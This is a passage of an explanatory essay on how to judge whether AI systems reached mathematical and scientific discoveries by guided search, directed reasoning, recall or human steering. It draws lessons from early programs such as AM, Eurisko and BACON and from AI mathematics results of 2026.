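# How to tell whether an AI agent found a new result by search or by reasoning across fields

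## What search and reasoning are, and why a result alone does not separate them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using software that lets it run programs, search the web or call other copies of itself. Since 2023, systems built on language models have produced new results in mathematics, software and science. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, to construct a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any previously known (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. That question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

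Even when evaluators know that a result is correct and new, they need to know how the agent found it to judge the agent's abilities. Guided search means producing many candidates, scoring them with a checker and using the scores to choose what to keep or try next. Directed reasoning means using inferences about the problem's structure to narrow the options, so that the agent needs to try only a few. Cross-domain reasoning is directed reasoning that solves a problem with an idea or method from a field in which people do not normally study that problem. An agent that depends on guided search should do well where there is a fast, reliable checker and enough computing power, and badly elsewhere. An agent that uses directed reasoning might also cope where each trial is slow or hard to judge.

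A finished result seldom shows whether search or reasoning produced it. Physics World describes a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that had gone unsolved for 60 years. Human mathematicians had started from Erdős's framing of it in probability theory. A language model took another route and reached a proof in less than a page. This looks like directed reasoning, possibly across fields, but the model could also have produced the same proof by generating a thousand bad ones and keeping the one that worked.

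### One turn of the loop

Most discovery systems have a proposer, a checker and a scaffold. The proposer, usually a language model, generates candidates. The checker determines whether a candidate is good; it can be a test suite, an experiment, a human judge or a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a formal proof). The scaffold is the software that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools and keeps or discards the model's outputs.

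FunSearch's work on the 512 points, which mathematicians call a cap set, shows how the parts fit together. People wrote the checker, which counts the points in a legal set. They also wrote a skeleton program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The model had to supply only the function that assigns priorities, and the first version of that function returned a constant. One turn of the loop then runs as follows:

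1. The scaffold draws two earlier functions from a database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, followed by the empty header of a version 2.
3. The model writes version 2.
4. The checker runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the set that comes out.
5. The scaffold throws away functions that crash, run too long or give an illegal set, and stores the others with their scores for later prompts.

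Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew roughly a million samples from the model this way. To stop the search from settling too early on one idea, the scaffold kept several separate populations of programs. It periodically emptied the worse half and restarted each of those populations from a good program in a surviving one.

AlphaEvolve, the successor (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), keeps this loop but edits whole files of code, and its prompts can include test results, literature and advice from the user. It needs only thousands of samples. In the paper's worked example, the prompt contains an image classifier with 86.2% accuracy. The model's reply begins with a diagnosis that the network has only three processing blocks, so more capacity and some protection against overfitting should help, and then gives the code edits. So even in this textbook case of guided search, a single step contains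 a small inference about what is wrong.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems of this type, each with 100 iterations. On the mathematical tasks, the median chain of edits from the starting program to the best one was six steps long, and the runs spent most of their budget on branches that contributed nothing to the best program. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The same final score could come from a new algorithm, from retuning the numbers in an old one, from recombining ideas the model already had, or from overfitting to the checker. They argue that telling these apart requires inspecting the search itself.

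A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. In a single long run, it receives a problem, writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) that can go on for many pages, and gives one answer at the end. In the simplest case, it receives no outside score along the way, and the model alone determines which lines to pursue. The run counts as one attempt, meaning one independent run of the proposer on a problem, whatever its length. On paper, it produces one candidate, compared with a million from the search.

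### A difference of degree

The contrast between search and reasoning is weaker within a reasoning trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines backtracking as a point in the trace where the model abandons or corrects an earlier idea, calculation or approach and adopts a new one. A model that takes up and drops forty ideas in one trace has made one attempt, but it has proposed and checked forty candidates.

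A model can also do this kind of search without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers before producing any output. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities first spread over several answers and then shifted towards one. In 32% of cases the model later dropped that answer, which was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. When the wrong options were easier to rule out, the exploration was 54% shorter. The experiment shows that a small model can search silently when choosing from a list, but not how much a large model does so when working on a theorem.

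Whether a trace backtracks or goes directly to an answer can depend on its first word. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions, and found that starting the trace with "Let" instead of "To" could change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. The same model, with the same knowledge, may therefore appear to search on one run and to reason on the next.

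In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. They called this the heuristic search hypothesis. On this view, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions (the checker) and a generator of possible ones (the proposer), and intelligence lies in generating good candidates early. For example, one could solve AX + B = CX + D by trying numbers for X until one fits, or by subtracting CX and then B from both sides and dividing by A − C. Newell and Simon counted the algebra as search too, in a tree with a single branch.

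The size of a search depends heavily on the number of options at each step. A search six steps deep has a million endpoints with ten options at each step, 64 with two, and only one with a single option. Newell and Simon observed that chess programs of their day sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred because they generated so few moves that were not worth considering. They concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and that a hard problem is one that would take a great deal of search if the solver knew less.

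If they are right, the difference between search and reasoning is one of degree, and the useful question is how much the proposer narrowed the possibilities before the checker narrowed them further. Evidence from AlphaEvolve is consistent with this view. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran it on 67 mathematical problems. On one of the easier ones, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive model. The gap tended to widen on harder problems, and on one of those the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. This suggests that better proposals reduce the amount of search needed, and that more search cannot always make up for weaker proposals.

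### Search outside the model and search inside it

What an evaluator can count depends on where the search takes place. When the search runs outside the model, the scaffold holds the candidates and a log can record every one. When it runs inside the model, the candidates exist only in the reasoning trace or in the network's internal activity. The model can also write programs that search. This is AlphaEvolve's usual mode for finding constructions, and one such program may test millions of them in 100 seconds, so a count of model calls leaves out these tests.

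OpenAI's July 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is hard to classify as search or reasoning. The conjecture states that a network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice, provided that no single link's removal would disconnect part of the network. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the proof took just under an hour. In OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, the company gave the model up to 64 agents at a time and told it to manage them as a search, even though getting one proof from one prompt sounds like a single act of reasoning. The model was told to start with diverse approaches, keep a register of families of ideas, mark stalled routes as blocked and have other agents look for flaws in every candidate proof. These instructions are a search scaffold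 written in English, and its checker is a group of language models, which is far less reliable than a program that counts points. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the proof combined methods that people had already tried and needed few new ideas.

A result described as "one run" or "one shot" may therefore have taken many attempts. *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore*, an essay on the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, suggests that "one shot" most plausibly describes the attempt that succeeded, since nobody builds an automatic grader for a single answer. A reported price can also leave out failed attempts. When OpenAI reported ten new mathematical results at under $2,000 each, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount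 on without success.

### Recall and steering

The agent may also have taken the answer, or something close to it, from its training data or the web, or a person may have guided it to the answer. Neither explanation depends on how well the agent searches or reasons.

Recall is hard to rule out because nobody has a complete index of what is already known. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that Erdős problem 397 was on a public list of open problems until people noticed that it had appeared on a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the list did not mark as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reviews a larger sweep of 700 listed problems, in which an AI system dealt with 13. Five of the solutions seemed new, and the other eight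 problems already had answers in the literature.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result shows a discovery to be new and not retrieved from training data. This argument works against retrieval of the whole answer but is weaker against retrieval of a near-answer. For example, AlphaEvolve produced a four-dimensional construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set that contains a line in every direction. Apart from trivial changes of variable, the construction matched a published one exactly outside a three-dimensional slice of the space. Georgiev and colleagues had not given the system that paper and took the match as a sign that it could find deep structure. That may be right, but the paper, or something derived from it, could also have been in the underlying model's training data.

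Checks for recall can raise confidence that an AI did not reproduce an existing result, but they cannot rule it out. After AI systems solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, a forum member with a good record of finding forgotten proofs looked for an earlier solution and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that one may still exist. Some people had also mistakenly believed that the proof relied on a human's observation, and the mathematician Terence Tao helped settle the matter by vouching that it did not.

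That mix-up concerned steering, which is easy to underrate because even a very small hint can greatly improve the result. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points. (Through every point of the plane there must be a line whose other points all belong to the set.) Without help, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. They then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but not how to build one, and it immediately found sets of that type. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the first type leaves out fewer than 100,000 points and the second about a million. AlphaEvolve could evidently produce the right idea all along, but it did not do so until a human set the target. The same team found that AlphaEvolve always did better when the person using it was an expert on the problem.

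Other forms of steering take longer and are harder to see in the result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Ernest Ryu worked with ChatGPT on a 42-year-old question in optimisation, as Quanta Magazine reports in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He checked each faulty proof, kept the correct parts and fed them back in a new prompt, doing by hand what the scaffold and checker do in FunSearch. Even OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover proof contained a hint, because it told the model to assume that a proof exists, so the model did not have to look for a counterexample.

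All of these explanations can apply at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars into the Navier–Stokes problem, and began after its researchers heard rumours that two other famous problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related questions, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned of from them. OpenAI said that it had not looked at their data and that the approaches appear to differ, but that it could not entirely rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The computer-checked proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how OpenAI's agents came to find it.

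### What each explanation predicts

An evaluator who can rerun the agent can learn more by changing the conditions than by studying the result, because the four explanations imply different outcomes under the new conditions.

| Explanation | Cut the budget | Alter the problem | Give a hint | Ask for the idea elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided search | Success falls as the number of candidates falls | Works again with a revised checker, at about the original cost | Large saving if the hint shrinks the space | Little saving; the search starts over |
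| Directed reasoning | Little change until the agent lacks room to work out the argument | Adapts the idea, or drops it if the reason for it has gone | Little gain if the agent already had the idea | Solves related problems in few tries |
| Recall | Little change | Fails, or gives the old answer to the new question | A clue to the source helps most | Works mainly where a published example exists |
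| Human steering | Little change while the advice stays | Fails until a person revises the advice | Large gain; removing earlier hints causes a large loss | Works if a person points out where the idea fits |

These are predictions for pure cases, and most real results will be mixtures. No column separates all four rows. A budget cut identifies guided search only if it also limits the search inside the model. An evaluator who allows one attempt instead of a hundred but leaves the length of the trace unlimited has cut only part of the search. Altering the problem is the better test for recall, provided the altered version is not also in the literature. The Nikodym result would fit either guided search or steering, so a test that adds a hint needs a second run in which the evaluator removes the advice the agent had before.

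Reusing an idea on a new problem is probably the most informative sign of directed reasoning, though the new problem has to differ enough from the original. Georgiev and colleagues found that a search program that works well for one number of points and dimensions is often a good start for others, and guided search alone can explain that. If an agent carried the idea into another field, guided search alone would be a less likely explanation.

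All four tests require access to the agent and money to run it. Few people outside OpenAI could repeat the Navier–Stokes effort at half the budget, so for the most expensive results an evaluator may have to rely on records of the original run.

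## What early discovery programs did, and how critics explained their success

In the 1970s and 1980s, several programs produced results that their developers called discoveries. Critics tried to work out how much of each discovery the program had made itself, and the programs were small enough to examine almost rule by rule.

### AM and its agenda

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, for his doctorate at Stanford University. The program began with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb (Lenat, *AM*, 1976). Lenat gave it no information about numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most slots started out empty. AM only chose slots and tried to fill them, but this often created new concepts, which had empty slots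 of their own.

AM kept its possible tasks on a list called the agenda, each with the reasons for doing it. One task, finding examples of sets, had three rated reasons: AM had no examples yet (100), an earlier task had failed for lack of them (100), and AM had just been working on a related concept (200). To set the task's priority, AM squared the ratings, added them up and took the square root, about 245 here. It then multiplied the result by a weighted average of the worth of the action, the slot and the concept. Because of the squaring, one reason rated 200 counted as much as four rated 100. AM carried out the task with the highest priority, added any new tasks that came up, and repeated the process.

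*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) describes how AM used hand-written rules to rate how interesting a concept was, for instance by the number of its examples or its links to concepts already rated as interesting. AM could test a conjecture on examples, but Lenat had written the rules that determined what deserved attention.

The path to prime numbers shows how the parts worked together:

1. AM looked for pairs of sets that were equal and found very few. A heuristic recommended weakening any test that almost always fails.
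2. AM weakened equality into a test of whether two lists have the same length.
3. Canonize, one of the starting concepts, used this test to produce one standard list for each length. These lists served as the numbers.
4. AM reached multiplication by several routes. A heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting function, which led to divisors.
5. Another heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases. The numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes.

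AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them acceptable, including about two dozen significant ones, and called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". One of the losers came from composing the operation of composition with itself. Two ideas were new to Lenat. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied in 1915. The other was a geometric use of Goldbach's conjecture. Lenat counted these as AM's two moments of insight, compared with about forty of "stupid misdirection", and noted that a person had to develop the best ideas by hand.

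### Competing explanations of AM's success

Lenat ran several experiments to find out which parts of AM mattered.

| Change to AM | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Give every starting concept the same worth | The same major discoveries, about three times more slowly |
| Choose at random from the top 20 tasks | About three times slower |
| Keep every task on the agenda, choose from all of them at random, and start with equal worths | At least a hundred times slower, with mostly worthless new concepts |
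| Remove the concept of equality | AM never reached numbers |
| Add a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry | AM defined parallel lines and congruent and similar triangles |

AM needed a sensible order of tasks, but the exact numbers used to rank them hardly mattered. After a single starting concept was deleted, AM no longer discovered numbers, which suggests that the starting concepts already contained much of the route to them. Lenat described the heuristics as "compiled hindsight" and warned that an author who already knows a result may unconsciously write heuristics that lead to it. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a version of the thesis's evaluation chapter, states that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" the discoveries.

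The most informative experiment would have been to remove all the heuristics and see what blind search could find. AM's design ruled this out because the heuristics proposed the tasks as well as ranking them, so without heuristics AM would have had no tasks to run. Lenat also could not easily measure each heuristic's contribution, because he had woven many of them together in the code.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, a case study of Lenat's program of the same name, argued that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Their introduction, reprinted in *AM* (1990), describes a general problem in which readers accept a written theory because the program works, even though the theory may not match the program in detail. Lenat's thesis described AM as a simple loop that ran separate rules. In the code, some groups of rules were single large blocks, and counting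 each block as one rule gave AM about 150 rules, not the 243 in the thesis. AM also ran a separate list of rules to suggest new tasks when the best task on the agenda had too low a priority.

Lenat accepted most of these corrections but maintained that he had described the basic control loop correctly. He also said that a fundamental source of AM's power was its ability to write and test tiny programs, which the thesis covered in the passages the critics had found obscure. A reader of the thesis could therefore have credited AM's mathematical heuristics with results that came from its program-writing machinery.

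Lenat's next explanation, in *EURISKO* (1983), was that AM worked by making small changes to short programs in Lisp, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics. For example, a Lisp test of whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then compares the rest of each list in the same way. Deleting the comparison of first items is a crude edit, but the resulting program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a useful mathematical idea.

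The same kinds of edits almost always ruined heuristics, because Lisp had no comparable connection to heuristics. Lenat and Brown developed this explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) and asked where the meaning of the discovered concepts "really resides". If they were right, Lenat did much of the narrowing when he chose the language, before AM had tried anything.

In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), a message to an AI mailing list, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich wrote that nobody had properly tested these explanations. He suspected that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. He hypothesized that AM's operations generated a space so full of interesting concepts that brute-force search would also find them, using more computation but without exponential growth. He pointed to Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had applied a set of operations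 by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, division, square roots and logarithms.

Shen's result is good evidence that arithmetic does not require AM's heuristics, although Shen still had to choose the operations. Lenat's hundredfold slowdown under random choice is consistent with either view, because Dietterich also expected brute force to need more computation, and one slowdown does not show how the computation needed grows with the depth of the search.

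The names of program parts can also make a program seem more capable than it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a procedure UNDERSTAND because the programmer hopes that it understands. He suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name like G0034 and checking whether it still seems to understand anything. By this test, AM's "interestingness" is a number that Lenat's rules raise and lower.

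Lenat cited McDermott's warning that labelling some rules "Operation heuristics" does not make them apply to every operation, and he added the geometry concepts to test whether they did. According to *Evaluating AM*, the rules were just as useful in geometry as in set theory and number theory. This is better evidence that the rules are general than their label is, but Lenat also chose the geometry concepts.

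### Eurisko and the Traveller tournament

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts, so it could modify and rate them. Its best-known result came from a tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered Eurisko's fleet in the 1981 American national tournament and won. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

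Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts describing the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle against another version and compared the two designs. It then proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner. If several rules fitted the result, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules limited later changes to the fleet. This was guided search with a simulator as the checker, but the program also generated and tested possible explanations for why a design had won.

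Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty large ships. Eurisko also included a tiny defensive ship that the enemy could hardly hit. The idea came by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat acknowledged that such findings had little to do with real naval design.

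Lenat's part in the win is harder to assess. Eurisko ran for about 1,300 hours, and every twelve hours or so he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. At that rate, he intervened about a hundred times. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. He told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played Traveller before the tournament, so he did not contribute skill at the game. He could still have saved the program days of work by recognising an unpromising heuristic.

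The 60/40 split was an estimate. To measure it, Lenat would have needed a run without his daily reviews. He would also have needed a run with the same simulator but only random alterations to measure what the heuristics added. He argued that random sampling was unlikely to work because each ship had about 50 parameters with about ten values each, which allows about 10^50 designs. This argument is strong against blind sampling but much weaker against random changes combined with selection, which is how Eurisko began.

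The second tournament provides better evidence of reasoning. From its battles in 1981, Eurisko had derived the heuristic that the best choice is usually almost extreme. Under the new rules, it used this heuristic to quickly design a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the winning fleet. An idea from one problem thus reduced the work on another, although both were versions of the same game. Lenat's total of 1,300 hours combines the two years, so the size of the saving is unknown.

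### BACON and Kepler's third law

*Scientific Discovery* (1987), by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, describes BACON, a program that looks for laws in tables of numbers. Its main rules were to report a law when a quantity stays constant, to calculate the ratio of two quantities that rise together, and to calculate their product when one rises while the other falls. Critics focused on what people had done before the program started.

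Kepler's third law states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. The table below shows BACON's rules applied to modern figures, with distance (D) as a multiple of the Earth's and period (P) in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
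| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P². This product is constant to within about 0.2%, which completes the derivation.

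BACON needed only three candidates, which is weak evidence of directed reasoning because blind search would also have been easy. If the powers of D and P can be whole numbers from −3 to 3, there are only 24 combinations, not counting inverses. BACON's rules reduced these 24 options to three, after the people who prepared the table had chosen its two columns from everything one might measure about the planets.

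David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that BACON received exactly the data it needed, in exactly the right form. They doubted that Kepler would have needed thirteen years if someone had handed him a list of distances and periods. In their view, forming a representation of a situation is a central part of thinking, and researchers who do it by hand leave only the easy part to the program.

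An experiment with people partly supports both sides. Yulin Qin and Simon, in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), gave 14 students the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Recordings of the students thinking aloud showed them searching through possible functions with heuristics similar to BACON's. Qin and Simon concluded that finding the law required only ordinary problem-solving.

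That conclusion seems right for the step from table to law. But that step was probably not what made the discovery hard, since 29% of the students could do it in a laboratory. The students also knew they were looking for a formula and which two quantities it should connect, whereas Kepler had to decide that this relationship was worth looking for.

Simon, who did not claim that BACON covered all of discovery, replied that finding problems, choosing representations and planning experiments are also forms of problem-solving that other programs can model. Deepak Kulkarni and Simon had described one such program, KEKADA, in 1988. It proposed and revised experiments as the biochemist Hans Krebs did when he was working out how the body makes urea. KEKADA shows that the approach is not limited to fitting formulas, but its success also depended on people, who supplied its heuristics and its knowledge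 of chemistry.

### The dispute over analogy programs

Chalmers and his co-authors made the same objection to the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that analogies match relations between things more than their surface features. In one example, the program compared the solar system to an atom. The input for the solar system recorded that the planets revolve around the Sun, which attracts them and is heavier than they are. The input for the atom used similar terms for the nucleus and electrons. Chalmers and his co-authors argued that whoever wrote the two descriptions had already seen the analogy. McDermott's renaming test supports this objection, because without the words "attracts" and "revolves" the program is matching two diagrams of a similar shape.

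Kenneth Forbus, Gentner, Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson replied in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception* (1998) that researchers can study how people match two situations separately from how they come to represent them. They also pointed out that the engine had worked on descriptions that other programs generated, with no changes for each new subject. Copycat, the program Hofstadter's group preferred, built its own representations, but only for puzzles about strings of letters, and its designers had hand-picked the concepts for those puzzles.

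Using descriptions that another program produced for a different purpose is a good answer to the charge of tailoring, but it does not show that a program could have found the useful comparison without help. In the atom example, people chose to compare the atom with the solar system, so the program never had to pick the solar system from all the other things it might have had descriptions of.

### A cross-field finding from literature search

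Systematic search can find connections between distant fields, even though such connections may look like a sign of reasoning. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed this in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In people with Raynaud's, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Swanson found papers reporting that these patients tend to have thicker blood and stickier platelets, and papers in a separate literature reporting that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help.

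In Swanson's pattern, if some papers link A to B and others link B to C, then A might affect C. A computer can apply this pattern to millions of papers, and Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that listed possible middle terms (B). The hard part is choosing which links matter, because a common term such as "blood" connects almost everything in medicine. In the fish oil case, Swanson made that choice using his own medical judgement.

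In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah tested Swanson's hypothesis directly by giving fish oil or olive oil to 32 patients with Raynaud's. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with the primary form, but not for those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The hypothesis, which Swanson had reached by combining published facts, was at least partly right.

Trials are too slow and expensive for testing thousands of suggestions, so researchers in literature-based discovery often check them against later publications. Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt described such a method in 2009. The evaluator chooses a cut-off date, gives the system only papers from before that date and has it rank new connections. The evaluator then counts how many of these connections appear in later papers, and how many new connections in those papers the system missed.

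This method prevents people from selecting the best outputs after the fact, but its score is only a rough guide to quality. Two terms can appear together in a later paper because the link is trivial, or because researchers tested it and found nothing. A correct idea that nobody has investigated counts as a failure. If the system uses a language model, the score may also be unreliable because the training data may include papers from after the cut-off.

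### Checks for new claims of discovery

The evaluator should first find out who chose the variables, the language, the operations and the starting ideas. Listing these choices, such as the skeleton program in FunSearch, is a start, but undoing one of them is more informative. For example, the evaluator could give BACON ten columns of planetary data, most of them irrelevant. BACON would then have 45 pairs of columns to consider, and the extra search would show how much work the original choice of two columns had saved.

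An evaluator also needs to know who picked the outputs, and when. Lenat's figures for AM let readers compare two dozen significant concepts with about 200 attempts. A final count like this would not be enough for Eurisko, because Lenat removed and rewarded heuristics during the run, which changed what the program tried next. An evaluator would need a log of those interventions, and ideally a second run without them.

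For decades, the public could not check whether the code for AM and Eurisko matched the published descriptions, because the code was unavailable. White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reported finding both programs in an archive of Stanford files that had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Eurisko now runs on a revived version of its original programming environment, with instructions from seveno4 in *EURISKO*. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of AM's main files is much newer than the others, so anyone who wants to repeat the thesis experiments must first work out which versions belong together. Reproducing Eurisko's tournament fleets would require both the right version of the code and a record of what Lenat kept and threw away each morning.

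## Three mathematical discoveries of 2026 examined closely

Evaluators can't inspect a large language model rule by rule, as AM's critics could inspect AM. For recent discoveries, they have to rely on the finished proofs, the remarks of mathematicians who studied them, and whatever the companies released about the runs. The records for three results from 2026 differ widely. OpenAI published part of the model's reasoning trace for the unit distance problem. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits on three lines, and anyone can check it by hand. A mathematician and a model together produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of code.

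### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonals have length 1. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65, each has 16 such neighbours, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

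The number 65 works well because of how it factors. Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both lie at distance √65 from the origin. Multiplying 65 by another prime that factors this way doubles the number of neighbours, but it also enlarges the circle they lie on. Including 17, for example, raises the number of neighbours from 16 to 32 and makes the circle's area 17 times as large, so the grid needs many more points.

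Erdős's grids have about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent slowly approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must tend to 1 for every arrangement. The best proven upper limit on the number of pairs, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

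Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes. The model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, called number fields. A field's degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to write down one of its numbers, so the Gaussian numbers have degree 2. The simplified construction works like this:

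1. Choose a field of degree 2f in which one fixed prime, such as 101, breaks into f pairs of factors. Choosing between the factors in each pair gives a number of combinations that grows exponentially with f.
2. Turn these combinations into numbers of size exactly 1. Some combinations go to waste here, but enough remain that the supply still grows exponentially.
3. Each number in the field has f different pictures as a point in the plane. Collect numbers whose size stays under a fixed limit in all f pictures, then keep only one picture. These are the points.
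4. Adding a number of size 1 to a point moves it by exactly distance 1, often onto another point in the collection.

The number of points therefore grows roughly like A^f, and the number of neighbours per point grows at least as fast as B^f, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. With n = A^f points, each point has at least about n^(log B/log A) neighbours, and this exponent does not shrink as n grows. In the simplified proof's worked example the exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive exponent is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

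The construction also needs fields of unlimited degree that stay compact, because otherwise the points would be too spread out. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to get infinite towers of such fields. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these towers well, but almost nobody had connected them with distances between points in a plane.

### How the model may have found the construction

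OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. It was not trained specifically for mathematics, scaffolded to search through proof strategies or aimed at this problem. Alon and colleagues state that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

In one passage of the trace, the model narrowed its options by inference. It reasoned that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It then wrote that this degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and turned to number fields.

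Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the trace, reported that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. When it reached the crucial one, it worked methodically towards the proof. If the trace is a fair record, the run contained a broad search followed by directed reasoning.

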